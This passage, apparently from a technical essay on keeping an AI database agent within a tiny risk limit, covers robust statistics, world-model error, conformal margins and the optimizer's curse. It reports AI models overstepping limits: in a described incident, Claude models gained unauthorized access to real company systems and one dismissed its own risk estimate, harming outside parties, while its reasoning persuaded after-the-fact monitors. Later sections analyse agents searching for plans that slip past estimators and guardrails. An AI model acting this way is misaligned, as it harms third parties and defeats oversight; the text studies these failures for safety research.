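If no restore can take more than 100 hours, 10,000 runs give a radius of 3.5 hours at 95% confidence, and the highest probability of loss is about 5%. Reducing the radius to 0.02 seconds would take more than 10¹⁵ runs. The difficulty grows with the number of uncertain quantities. Kuhn and colleagues note in their 2019 tutorial that with N data points in m dimensions, the distance between the recorded data and the true distribution can't be relied on to shrink faster than N^(−1/m). For a simulator with ten inputs, halving the distance would take about a thousand times as much data.

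A limit that Deo and Murthy call the 1/N barrier underlies all these formulas. Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, N observations aren't enough to identify a decision whose failure probability is below 1/N. In their transport example with 1,000 observations, the method that used only the recorded data never achieved a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, however strict the target. They get past the barrier by assuming that the tail is regular and extrapolating, so the result depends on the assumed tail, as it did for the restore times.

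A 95% confidence level is far too low for the database agent, as it was for the Bayesian guardrail. The formulas also assume that future actions resemble the recorded ones.

An assessor can estimate a radius by bootstrapping, which Heinlein and colleagues suggest as one approximation. She draws a new sample of the same size from her data, with repeats allowed, and refits the model. After doing this many times, she makes the set large enough to include most of the refitted models. For the 50 stress measurements discussed earlier, the 10% error in the standard deviation corresponds to a Kullback–Leibler radius of about 0.01. Bootstrapping measures the uncertainty in fitting a model, but every new sample contains only values from the original data, so resampling a record with no losses never produces a loss.

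Assessors often choose the radius by cross-validation. They fit the model on part of the data with several radii and keep the radius that does best on the rest. This can work for a limit of 5%. At a limit of 10⁻⁷, the held-back data almost never contain a catastrophe, so every radius looks equally safe and the assessor keeps the one that performs best otherwise, usually the smallest.

The company must then choose the size of the ambiguity set by judgment. Rahimian and Mehrotra describe a method that balances the loss from trusting the nominal model too much against the loss from being too pessimistic, but this brings back the trade-off between safety and cost that the company set a fixed limit to avoid. It may be easier to ask how wrong the nominal model would have to be before the agent broke the limit. If the nominal probability is 10⁻⁸, the agent stays within its limit as long as the likelihood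 ratio is at most 10. Engineers can discuss whether any route to data loss might be more than ten times as likely as the simulator implies. For a set defined by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the corresponding threshold is 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, and they would struggle to say whether the divergence is below it.

### Is the caution excessive?

Critics of worst-case methods have a good case, because the sets in this section can raise a probability of 10⁻⁷ to 0.1%, 3.6% or 5%, often through distributions that nobody believes in. An agent under such constraints would delete nothing, and the company would switch them off or pick a radius small enough to let the agent work, whether or not the model was accurate enough to justify it.

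The reply is that the numbers are large because the assessor knows little. If she knows only the mean and variance of stress, a 3.6% chance of loss is consistent with everything she knows. The normal model gives a lower figure, 10⁻⁷, because it adds an assumption about the tail that 50 measurements can't support. If she knows more, she can use it to narrow the set, for example by ruling out distributions that concentrate stress on two values or by requiring the tail to fall smoothly. The robust calculation then shows how much each assumption lowers the probability.

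Knowing the distribution of each uncertain quantity is especially useful. Deo and Murthy show that if only the dependence between the quantities is unknown, the cost of meeting a strict limit rises by at most a constant factor. Suppose a record is lost only if both the live copy and the backup fail, and each fails when its normally distributed stress exceeds its capacity. The probability of losing the record must not exceed 10⁻⁷. If the failures are independent, each copy can fail with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, which takes a capacity of 3.4 standard deviations. If the copies might always fail together, each can fail with probability at most 10⁻⁷, which takes a capacity of 5.2. A company that is still buying equipment can afford the extra capacity. But if it already has the smaller system, not knowing whether the failures are linked raises the highest possible risk from 10⁻⁷ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁴.

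Estimates without any allowance for error are also likely to be too low. Kuhn and colleagues' tutorial describes the optimizer's curse, in which choosing the option with the lowest estimated risk tends to select one whose risk has been underestimated. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that all have a true risk of 10⁻⁷, and its estimates are typically off by a factor of three in either direction. The lowest estimate will usually be around 6 × 10⁻⁹, about sixteen times too low. To make up for this, a plan's estimated risk has to be below the limit by some margin.

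*Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson, 2026) applies Wasserstein chance constraints with less extreme risk limits to scheduling power generators and allocating staff. When the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, the robust method was more conservative, which can raise operating costs. When the distribution had shifted, it left much less demand unmet, and its total cost was up to 76.5% lower than that of a standard machine-learning method. The two methods also differed in other ways, so the ambiguity set may not account for all of the improvement.

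Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann also defend worst-case decisions by pointing to ambiguity aversion, people's preference for known risks over unknown ones. In Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mixture. But a company could reasonably not share this preference. Its risk limit is a better argument for worst-case decisions, because the limit applies to the true probability. If one plausible distribution puts the agent over the limit, the company doesn't know that the agent is within it. Unlike the Bayesian averages and guardrails described earlier, the robust constraint ignores how plausible that distribution is, so it matters a great deal who chose the boundary of the set and why.

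For the database agent, a likelihood-ratio set around a deliberately pessimistic model is probably the most useful choice, because its factor of safety is easy to interpret and still works at a probability of 10⁻⁷. This set covers only a single action. For a sequence of actions, the assessor has to propagate the set from each action to the next, and the allowance can grow at every step.

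## Planning over many steps with a learned world model

An agent can take a hundred steps to migrate a database. It copies tables, checks the copies, redirects applications and deletes the old tables, and the risk of that deletion depends on the earlier steps. To compare plans before acting, the agent needs a world model, which predicts the state of the database after each action. Developers often train such models on records of past actions. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) lists compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent challenges.

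### How small errors add up

Suppose that in every state, the world model's prediction for the next step is within a total variation distance δ of the truth. The predicted and true distributions then overlap by at least 1 − δ, and at least a fraction 1 − δ of the remaining overlap survives each further step. After T steps, the overlap is at least (1 − δ)ᵀ. If the assessor treats permanent loss as a state that the database can never leave, the state after T steps shows whether a catastrophe has happened. Therefore

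|predicted probability − true probability| ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ ≤ Tδ

With T = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the possible error is about 10⁻². With 500 migrations a year, the allowance is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per migration, so the error could be 5,000 times the allowance. To keep the error within the allowance, δ would have to be at most 2 × 10⁻⁸, and at that value there would be no room for the risk the model predicts.

Lobel and Parr (2024) derive the overlap bound in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* and give a two-state example that reaches it. In a database version of this example, a cleanup job might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the last usable copy at every step. A world model that leaves out this job but is otherwise perfect predicts no risk, while the true risk over 100 steps is 0.995%.

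The simulation lemma, an older result, bounds the error in an agent's predicted total reward or cost, which can grow with the square of the number of steps. If every step has a cost, the forecast for step t can be off by about tδ, and these errors add up to about T²δ/2 over T steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this growth as the reason some researchers let a learned model predict fewer than ten steps ahead. Checking the real database every ten steps stops the predicted state from drifting, but it would not reveal the risk from the cleanup job. Each ten-step forecast could still be too low by 10⁻³, and ten such errors add up to the same 10⁻².

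These are worst cases. A model could be wrong about which of two harmless log messages comes next and still give the right probability of losing data. Errors in states that the agent never reaches don't matter either. The version of the lemma in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) accounts for this by comparing the two models' distributions over whole trajectories under one policy (a rule for choosing actions). But an assessor who knows only δ can't tell harmless errors from dangerous ones. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements must come from how developers train the model, because tighter analysis can't remove the dependence on the number of steps.

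### Worst-case probabilities at every step

The assessor can instead give each step its own ambiguity set and calculate the worst case for the whole plan. The usual framework is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and transition probabilities. These probabilities give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action. In a robust MDP, they can take any values in an ambiguity set, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst case. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) treats this as a game against an imaginary opponent who chooses the probabilities.

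Let V_t(s) be the lowest worst-case probability of catastrophe that the agent can achieve from state s with t steps left. It is 1 if the records are already lost, and 0 if they are intact and no steps remain. In all other cases,

V_t(s) = min over actions a of [max over P in the set for (s, a) of Σ P(s′) V_(t−1)(s′)]

where the sum is over the possible next states s′. A computer starts with the last step and works backward, finding one worst distribution at a time. Much of the literature also discounts later outcomes, but an assessor who wants a probability shouldn't do this. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a catastrophe at step 100 would count as only 0.37 of a catastrophe.

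Suppose a migration loses records only if the backup fails (nominal probability 10⁻⁴) and the live copy then fails too (10⁻³), for a nominal risk of 10⁻⁷. If each transition can be up to twice as likely as in the nominal model, the worst case is 4 × 10⁻⁷. If a catastrophe required ten rare failures in a row, the worst case would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the nominal risk. Ordinary steps add little, because an outcome that is already almost certain can't become much more likely. With total variation sets, by contrast, the worst-case risk grows with the number of steps. A radius of 10⁻⁴ lets the opponent move that much probability straight to permanent loss at every step, which adds up to about 10⁻² over 100 steps.

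The backward calculation relies on rectangularity, the assumption that the opponent's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choices for any others. The worst case after a backup failure is then the same however the failure happened, so the computer can solve each state separately. If the choices are linked, a distribution that is worst in one state may force a milder one in another, and the computer must consider all the states together. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that without assumptions about the set of distributions the opponent can choose from, even approximating a policy's worst-case cost is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

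Rectangularity makes the risk estimate more cautious because it allows combinations of probabilities that can't occur together. Suppose heavy load doubles the probability that the backup fails and halves the probability that the live copy fails, while light load does the reverse. The risk that both fail is 10⁻⁷ under either load. The worst case in a rectangular set combines the higher probability of each failure, which gives a risk of 4 × 10⁻⁷.

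Some weaker versions of the assumption keep the problem solvable. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) explains that in the strictest version, the opponent sees the agent's action before choosing the probabilities, while in a milder one, the opponent must choose them first. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, the agent can rely on either of two backup providers, exactly one of which is broken. The provider it picks is always the broken one under the strict version, but under the milder version it can toss a coin and be right half the time. Grand-Clément also covers "lightning does not strike twice" sets, which limit how many states can depart from their nominal probabilities. If only one can, the worst case in the two-failure example falls to 2 × 10⁻⁷.

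Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, apply worst-case planning to models that robots learn from camera images. For each state and action, their method searches for the worst next state within a set around the model's prediction. In a simulation where a car's steering randomly reversed, they tested the method on 1,000 trajectories, half of which would crash under the worst disturbances. With a safety filter that relied on the ordinary predictions, 11.4% of trajectories failed, compared with 6.1% for a filter that used the worst of ten sampled predictions and 3.8% for theirs. On a real robot arm, their filter reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

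The method also excludes predicted states that look unlike the training data, because a learned model can produce physically impossible states, and planning to avoid those would make the robot refuse safe actions. But if the training records contain no permanent data loss, for example, the method may exclude a correct prediction of that catastrophe as implausible.

### The scenario approach

The scenario approach uses real cases instead of the world model's probabilities. The assessor collects N independent cases, such as recorded combinations of load, disk faults and restore times, and picks the best plan that would have been safe in all of them.

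Suppose she chooses among K plans that she listed in advance. A plan with a risk above ε is safe in all N cases with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is about e^(−εN). By the union bound, the chance that any such plan passes is at most K times this. To keep that chance below β, she needs

N ≥ ln(K/β)/ε

For ε = 10⁻⁷, β = 5% and 1,000 plans, this is about 99 million cases. With a single plan, it is 30 million, as in the rule of three.

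A plan with continuously adjustable settings, such as how long to keep old tables, has infinitely many versions. If the problem is convex and has d settings, a standard sufficient number is

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d)

The number of settings, d, matters because at most d of the cases determine the best plan, and removing any of the others would not change it. With ten settings, ε = 10⁻⁷ and β = 5%, she needs 260 million cases. If each irreversible action supplies one case, the database agent would take 26,000 years to collect them. Raising the confidence by reducing β to one in a million less than doubles the number of cases needed. Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn-To-Propagate* that the guarantees extend to nonconvex problems only under further conditions, including a bound on how many cases determine the plan.

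A computer could generate 260 million cases from the world model fairly quickly, but the guarantee would then leave out model error.

### Conformal margins

Conformal prediction adds a safety margin to the world model's forecasts, based on the model's past errors. Suppose the assessor has compared forecast and actual restore times in n past migrations and recorded the largest error in each. If the next migration is of the same kind, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors, so the chance that it exceeds all n past errors is at most 1/(n + 1).

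With data from 99 past migrations, a planner can add the largest past error to each new forecast as a safety margin, with at most a 1% chance that the margin is too small. To lower that chance to 0.1%, 99 cases are too few, so the standard method sets the margin to infinity and no plan can pass. In general, n calibration cases can't support a limit below 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 10⁻⁷ requires at least 9,999,999 cases.

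This is a third of the number from the rule of three, because the conformal guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the sets of calibration cases the assessor might have collected. With 9,999,999 cases, there is still a 37% chance that the particular margin she calculated is exceeded with probability above 10⁻⁷.

The method does keep errors from accumulating over steps. It calibrates the margin using the largest error from each migration, so the margin covers all 100 steps and the assessor doesn't have to multiply the risk of one step by 100. But each migration then counts as only one calibration case.

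### Robot-planning experiments in 2026

In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) tested such margins on a simulated car and drone. Each planning problem was a square arena with five random obstacles and a goal. They measured how far the robots strayed from their predicted paths in 100 calibration problems, then enlarged the obstacles and shrank the goal by the resulting margin. The drone's world model was a neural network trained without the random disturbances the drone later faced.

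They tried required success rates from 30% to 90% on 100 new problems. For the drone, about 80% of the plans succeeded at the 30% setting and all of them did at the 90% setting, compared with about 55% for plans made without a margin. These rates count only the problems for which the planner found a plan, and larger margins made plans harder to find. The 90% setting corresponds to a risk limit of 10%, the lowest they tried, and with 100 calibration cases the method could not have gone below about 1%. The guarantee is an average over all arenas, so the risk in an unusually crowded one could be higher. The theory requires the margin to cover every plan that works in the model, but the researchers approximated this with ten plans per problem.

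Figueiredo and colleagues carry Wasserstein sets through nonlinear dynamics. If a step can multiply the distance between two states by at most L, it can multiply the set's radius by at most L too. In their benchmark with a tractor and trailer, L was 1.21 and plans took about 90 steps, so the radius could grow about 28 million times. To prevent this, their planner stops at promising points, runs fresh samples through the plan so far, and learns a new, smaller set. It did this about ten times per tractor plan, or roughly every nine steps, and the radius grows less than sixfold over nine steps.

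The planner succeeded in all 20 trials on each of five benchmarks. Without relearning, it never succeeded. The researchers then ran 5,000 simulations of the resulting plans and saw no unsafe outcome, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 × 10⁻⁴ on the probability of one. The formal guarantee is much weaker. In one vehicle maze, the risk limit was 5% at each step and the plans averaged 68 steps, so the limits for a whole plan add up to 340%. The method also assumes that the equations of motion are correct and only the random disturbances are unknown. For the tractor, the same trained neural network supplied the equations and stood in for the real tractor, so the experiment did not test the effect of errors in the network.

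Gracia and colleagues study robots with linear dynamics and a controller that corrects deviations from the planned path. With this controller, the radius of the robot's ambiguity sets stays bounded however long the plan is, so the robot can learn the sets once and reuse them. The researchers used 10⁸ samples and ran the planner 100 times in each environment. In one test with a narrow gap, the best version of their planner found a path every time, while two planners that used only means and covariances never did. In simulation, the plans succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. The paper gives the required probabilities of safety as 0.01 and 0.02, but these are presumably the allowed risks.

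For a single fixed plan, 10⁸ clean runs would support a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁸. The ambiguity sets give a much weaker bound. With that many samples, the radius of the set for a two-dimensional position is still at least about 10⁻⁴ of a typical deviation, so the robot would have to stay about 1,000 typical deviations away from every obstacle to bring the bound down to 10⁻⁷.

The lowest limits in these three studies are 1% per step, which is 100,000 times the database agent's limit per action. A 1% risk may be acceptable for a robot that can try again, but at that rate an agent taking 10,000 irreversible actions a year could lose customer records about a hundred times a year.

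### Agreement between world models

An agent can also train several world models, called an ensemble, and compare their predictions. The models usually share a design and a dataset, but each starts from different random settings or trains on a different resample of the data. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where the models have to extrapolate. The agent can refer the decision about an action to a person when the predictions differ too much, or it can require the risk limit to hold under every model, which makes the ensemble a small ambiguity set.

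Ensembles are good at revealing when a prediction rests on little data. Suppose five members each train on a resample of 10,000 recorded sessions, with repeats allowed, and only one session shows a deletion that also removed a backup. Each resample has a 37% chance of leaving that session out, so there is an 89% chance that some members train on it and others don't. Their predictions for similar deletions are then likely to differ, which gives the assessor a reason to look more closely.

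Ensembles are much worse at revealing missing evidence. If such deletions occur in only 1 session in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that the 10,000 records contain none. All five members may then estimate the risk as near zero, and their agreement shows only that they learned from the same records. Part of each member's error is shared by all of them, because of gaps in the data or a common design, and the rest is specific to that member. Disagreement measures only the specific part, and adding members averages out only that part. Training members on records from different storage providers would reduce the shared error, but not for a hazard that is missing from all the records.

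Agreement among the five ensemble members would be weak evidence that a plan's risk is as low as 10⁻⁷, even if the members shared no error. If the real system differed from them only as much as they differ from one another, it would be riskier than all five one time in six, by the same ranking argument that gives the conformal limit of 1/(n + 1). The odds are worse if the agent searches many plans for the one with the lowest predicted risk, because of the optimizer's curse.

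## Agents that estimate their own risk

An agent that searches many plans for one with a low estimated risk is subject to the optimizer's curse. A risk limit makes this worse, because the agent may act only if it has a plan with a low estimate, and it can find one by searching even when every plan is dangerous.

### Searching for a plan that passes

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, three projects are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks that project should expect a disappointment of 0.85. The disappointment shrinks when the true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of their figures, but this pattern still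 held.

In this example, the error makes the forecast wrong but does little harm to the decision, because the project with the highest estimate is still a sensible choice if the three estimates are equally reliable. An agent with a risk limit compares its estimate with a fixed number, so the same error can lead it to approve a plan it should have refused. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* describes this problem for budgets. Even if each plan's cost estimate is right on average, the plans that pass the test tend to be those whose costs were underestimated.

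Suppose the database agent draws up 1,000 plans for a job that needs one irreversible action. Each plan has a true risk of 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the limit. The agent's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so about two-thirds of them are within a factor of ten of the truth. A plan passes if its estimate is at least two standard deviations too low, which happens 2.3% of the time. About 23 plans therefore pass, although all of them exceed the limit. The lowest estimate will typically be around 6 × 10⁻⁹, which is well below the limit and about 1,700 times lower than the true risk.

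The next table shows how many plans pass, on average, when none of them should.

| Standard deviation of the error | 10 plans | 1,000 plans | 1 million plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude | 1.6 | 159 | 159,000 |
| 1 order of magnitude | 0.23 | 23 | 23,000 |
| Half an order of magnitude | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 32 |

With errors of one order of magnitude, the agent can expect one false pass in every 44 plans it tries. With errors of half an order of magnitude, it can expect one in about 32,000. But an agent can easily produce 32,000 plans by changing the order of steps or the size of batches.

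These figures hold only if the errors are independent. If all 1,000 estimates share one error, there is a 2.3% chance that all the plans pass, and otherwise none does, so searching makes no difference. Real estimates have both shared and independent errors, and a search exploits only the part that varies between plans. That part is likely to be largest for unusual plans, about which the world model has little data.

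The problem remains even if the list includes a few safe plans. If 10 of the 1,000 plans have a true risk of 10⁻⁸, about 8 of them pass, along with 22 or 23 dangerous ones. An agent that then picks the most useful plan that passed has roughly a 73% chance of breaking the limit, assuming usefulness is unrelated to risk. Picking the plan with the lowest estimate would usually give a safe one here, but agents with a risk limit normally pick the most useful plan whose estimate is within the limit.

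Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate toward what the analyst expected beforehand. Suppose the assessor knows that the risks of such plans center on 10⁻⁵ and vary by about one order of magnitude, the same as the estimation error. Plans estimated at 10⁻⁷ then have an average risk of about 4 × 10⁻⁶, forty times the limit of 10⁻⁷. A plan would need an estimate of about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to bring its average risk down to the limit. This threshold has the advantage of staying the same however many plans the agent has searched, but the assessor must know how risky such plans usually are to set it, and for a new agent she may have only a guess.

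### When training does the searching

Many safe reinforcement learning methods train the agent to maximize its reward minus λ times a learned estimate of cost. They raise λ while the estimated cost is above its limit and lower it while the estimate is below. Training therefore favors actions with a high reward and a low estimated cost, including actions whose cost is underestimated. Once enough of these actions bring the estimated cost under the limit, λ falls, and the agent has less reason to avoid cost even if the true cost is still too high.

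The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) notes that optimization can favor actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. One of its examples of work on planning failures is CAP (Conservative and Adaptive Penalty), which adds a penalty for the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost and adjusts the penalty using the costs the agent actually incurs. That feedback is useful for frequent, minor violations. But an agent that has never lost customer records has no such feedback about permanent loss, so it would not find out that the penalty was too small.

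Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, measured how much an optimizer can undo a safety margin. Their experiments involve engineering design, not reinforcement learning, but the problem has the same structure. A learned model stands in for a slow simulator, and an optimizer searches for the cheapest design that the model accepts. With no margin, 49% of the chosen designs for a membrane reactor, 37% for a chemical plant and 51% for a water network broke the real constraint. Adding a conformal margin that covered the model's error for about 90% of random designs barely changed the violation rates, which were then 49%, 35% and 49%.

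A simple example shows how this can happen. Let a design consist of two numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 1, and call it safe if u + v ≤ 1. Suppose the learned model omits u, so its constraint is v ≤ 1. Its error is u, so a margin of 0.9 covers 90% of random designs and tightens the constraint to v ≤ 0.1. An optimizer that maximizes both numbers then chooses u = 1 and v = 0.1, which is unsafe. It will choose this design every time, because the margin accounts only for how common large errors are, not for which designs have them.

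Thind and colleagues also checked whether the margin was simply weak near the edge of what the model accepts. They found that most of the loss in coverage came from the optimizer's choice of designs. In tests on the reactor and the plant, the margin covered as few as 17% of the chosen designs. Coverage of random designs equally close to the edge was 12 to 70 percentage points higher in almost every run. When the researchers added a penalty that pulled the optimizer away from the edge, coverage of the chosen designs rose to 100% in 28 of 30 runs.

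### How well agents predict their own failures

An agent that asks itself how likely its plans are to fail is also using a learned estimate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%, so they underestimated their chance of failure by a factor of 3.4 (23% instead of 78%). Asking the model to look for bugs gave the best calibration, which suggests that part of the overconfidence comes from how people ask the question.

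*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them. Here too, every model overestimated its success rate. The more capable Claude models seemed less overconfident than the weaker ones, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The models answered without a separate reasoning stage, so newer reasoning models may do better.

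To stay within a risk limit, an agent needs risk estimates that are correct on average and that also separate dangerous plans from safe ones for the same job. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) suggests that the second requirement is harder to meet. The study used small Qwen models on ALFWorld, a set of text-only household tasks, and measured how often an agent was more confident in a run that went on to succeed than in one that went on to fail. Guessing would score 50%. Two untrained agents had some idea of which tasks were hard but almost none of which attempt would work. In the first few steps, they scored about 83% when the runs came from different tasks. For runs of the same task, judged at the first step, they scored 53% and 40%.

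The agents' confidence became more informative as a run went on, reaching 65% within a task when the researchers included all steps. But the number of steps taken so far was a better predictor, at 75% for one agent and 68% for the other. Long runs tend to be the ones going wrong, and counting steps doesn't require asking the agent.

All three studies concern ordinary failures, which happened often enough to count. An agent that underestimates its risk by a factor of three at these rates might underestimate it by a factor of a thousand when the true probability is 10⁻⁷, or might be unable to form a meaningful estimate at all.

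Words are an even poorer way to report a small risk. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models what probability each of 11 expressions conveyed, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but most gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people give them. For "possible", the models averaged about 51%, compared with about 37% in earlier studies of people. The researchers also asked each model to turn a number into a word and, in a separate query, the word back into a number. Most models returned a number near the original, but a few did no better than chance.

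The models had to answer in whole numbers from 0 to 100, so they couldn't express a risk between zero and 1%. An agent that calls a deletion "very unlikely" to destroy the records could mean 1 in 20 or 1 in 20 million, and the company needs to know which. Asking for a power of ten would let the agent express the difference, though this study doesn't show whether models can use such a scale well.

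### A wrong belief about the setting

Even a careful agent cannot reliably estimate its risk if it is wrong about where it is working. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation while taking actions that harmed outside parties.

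The model had plenty of evidence that it was not in a simulation. Anthropic showed separate instances of the same model each tool output from the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It even took other companies' reactions to its actions as scripted parts of the exercise.

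The researchers also replayed the incident, interrupting it to question the model. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it dismissed that figure as a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. In the cases where the model admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it then claimed to be certain that everything was simulated 56% of the time. It stopped or reduced its actions only 7% of the time.

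Under a risk limit, either estimate should have ruled out the action. If an action is sure to do harm on a real system, a 5% chance that the system is real makes the risk 5%, which is 500,000 times a limit of 10⁻⁷. At a 1% chance, the risk is still 100,000 times too high. To stay within the limit, an agent would have to be wrong less than once in 10 million times when it concludes that a system is simulated, and being told that it has no internet access can't justify that much confidence.

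A more accurate estimate might not have helped, because what the model stated had little effect on what it did. In replays, Anthropic added stronger signs that the system was real just before the model committed to the harmful plan. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the out-of-bounds action in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet reliably stopped the model from pursuing its original route.

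Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In one replay, it gave a 95% probability that it was authorized, but when asked who had authorized it, it conceded that no one had.

Anthropic used language models to classify many of these replies and is more confident in the comparisons between conditions than in the exact percentages. Its newer models did better in simulated versions of the exercise, taking severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Because those tests were simulations, they can't show how the models would behave on a real system they mistook for a simulation.

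The database agent could make the same kind of mistake if someone told it that it was working on a test copy. Suppose a deletion would have a 1 in 100 chance of destroying the last copy if the data were live. The deletion meets the limit only if the chance that the data are live is at most 1 in 100,000. If the agent is certain that the data are a test copy, as it was told, it will estimate the risk as zero. The company can deal with this more easily than the agent can, by trying the agent's credentials on the live system before the job starts and removing any that work.

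### Who should make the estimate

An agent probably has more information about its own plan than any other estimator. It has read the files, and it has access to its reasons for each step and to what it intends to do next. A separate estimator that is given only a proposed deletion may have no record that the agent skipped a backup check forty steps earlier.

Extra information doesn't always produce a better estimate. Kaddour and colleagues found that predictions made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterward, even though the reviews had strictly more information. The difference was not always significant. In the Mythos 5 incident, the instances that saw each piece of evidence without its history interpreted it more accurately. An agent's context includes its own earlier decisions and arguments, which can bias how it interprets new evidence.

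A separate estimator's main advantage is that the agent hasn't chosen the plan by looking for the estimator's mistakes, but this advantage is mostly lost if the agent can consult the estimator freely. In the example with 1,000 dangerous plans, suppose the agent picks one of the 23 that passed its own test and submits it to a second estimator, whose errors are just as large but independent. The plan has only a 2.3% chance of passing the second test. If the agent may submit all 23, the chance that at least one passes rises to 41%. If it can run the second estimator on all 1,000 plans while it is searching, about 23 of them will pass the second test.

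Training can have the same effect without any search at run time. If a developer rewards the agent whenever the estimator approves its plan, the agent will learn to write plans that get approved, including some that the estimator misjudges. A predictor with no goals of its own, such as the one Bengio and colleagues propose, would have no reason to favor a low estimate, but an agent could still search for the predictor's errors.

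The second estimator also has to make different mistakes from the agent. Another copy of the same model may share the agent's blind spots, as members of an ensemble do, and the agent may be able to persuade it. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. The same monitors caught the other incidents, and new monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the Mythos 5 behavior. An estimator that sees the agent's commands and tool outputs but not its arguments would be harder to persuade, though it would lose some of the information about the plan that made the agent's own estimate attractive.

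### Fresh estimates and limits on search

The simplest protection is to discard the risk estimate that the agent used to choose the plan and make a new estimate. Thind and colleagues do this for their learned constraints. They tune a margin on one set of problems, then keep it fixed while the optimizer solves 300 new ones. The real simulator checks each answer, and they certify the margin for a 12% risk limit only if at most 19 of the 300 answers fail. On further problems, the 22 certified margins they tested had violation rates of at most 5%, while the 8 rejected margins had rates of 13% to 20%.

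The certificate covers the optimizer's choices because those are what the test checks. But by the rule of three, even 300 passing checks can't support a risk limit much below 1%.

For a single plan, the company can run the simulator again with new random numbers, but this corrects only for sampling error. To catch model error as well, the company needs a different model, or at least a different source of information about the part of the plan that the low estimate depends on.

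A company can also limit the number of attempts. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested a separate guardrail on agents that operate a desktop computer. When the guardrail blocks an action, it gives the reason, and the agent may revise the action at most twice before the run ends. In the example, a dangerous plan would have a 6.7% chance of getting past the second estimator in three attempts, compared with 41% in 23 attempts. The explanation helps an honest agent fix its plan, but it also reveals why the guardrail blocked the action, so later attempts may be more likely to get through than the first.

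In OSGuard's tests, a weak guardrail let most unsafe runs through even with this limit. On 45 tasks with hidden hazards, such as files the agent had to leave alone, the agent finished 17 (37.8%) unsafely without the guardrail and 15 (33.3%) with it. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe success and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that would have been safe. In a separate test on single actions, the guardrail's reported precision and overall score imply that it missed about 31% of the unsafe ones. If such misses were independent, an agent that proposed three different unsafe actions would get at least one past the guardrail about two-thirds of the time.

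If the company can't limit the search, it can require a lower estimate instead. Suppose the agent's estimates have errors of one order of magnitude and every plan it tries only just breaks the limit. To keep the chance of any false pass to at most 5%, the threshold must be 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ for one plan, about 10⁻¹¹ for 1,000 plans and about 5 × 10⁻¹³ for a million. The first thousandfold increase in plans requires lowering the threshold by a factor of about 170, and the second by a further factor of only about 30.

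When extra simulation is needed, the amount is also modest, because the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of plans, as in the scenario approach. But the company has to count every plan the agent considered, including those it dropped before writing anything down. If the agent is a language model that compares options in its reasoning, that number may be unknown.

### Runtime risk predictors

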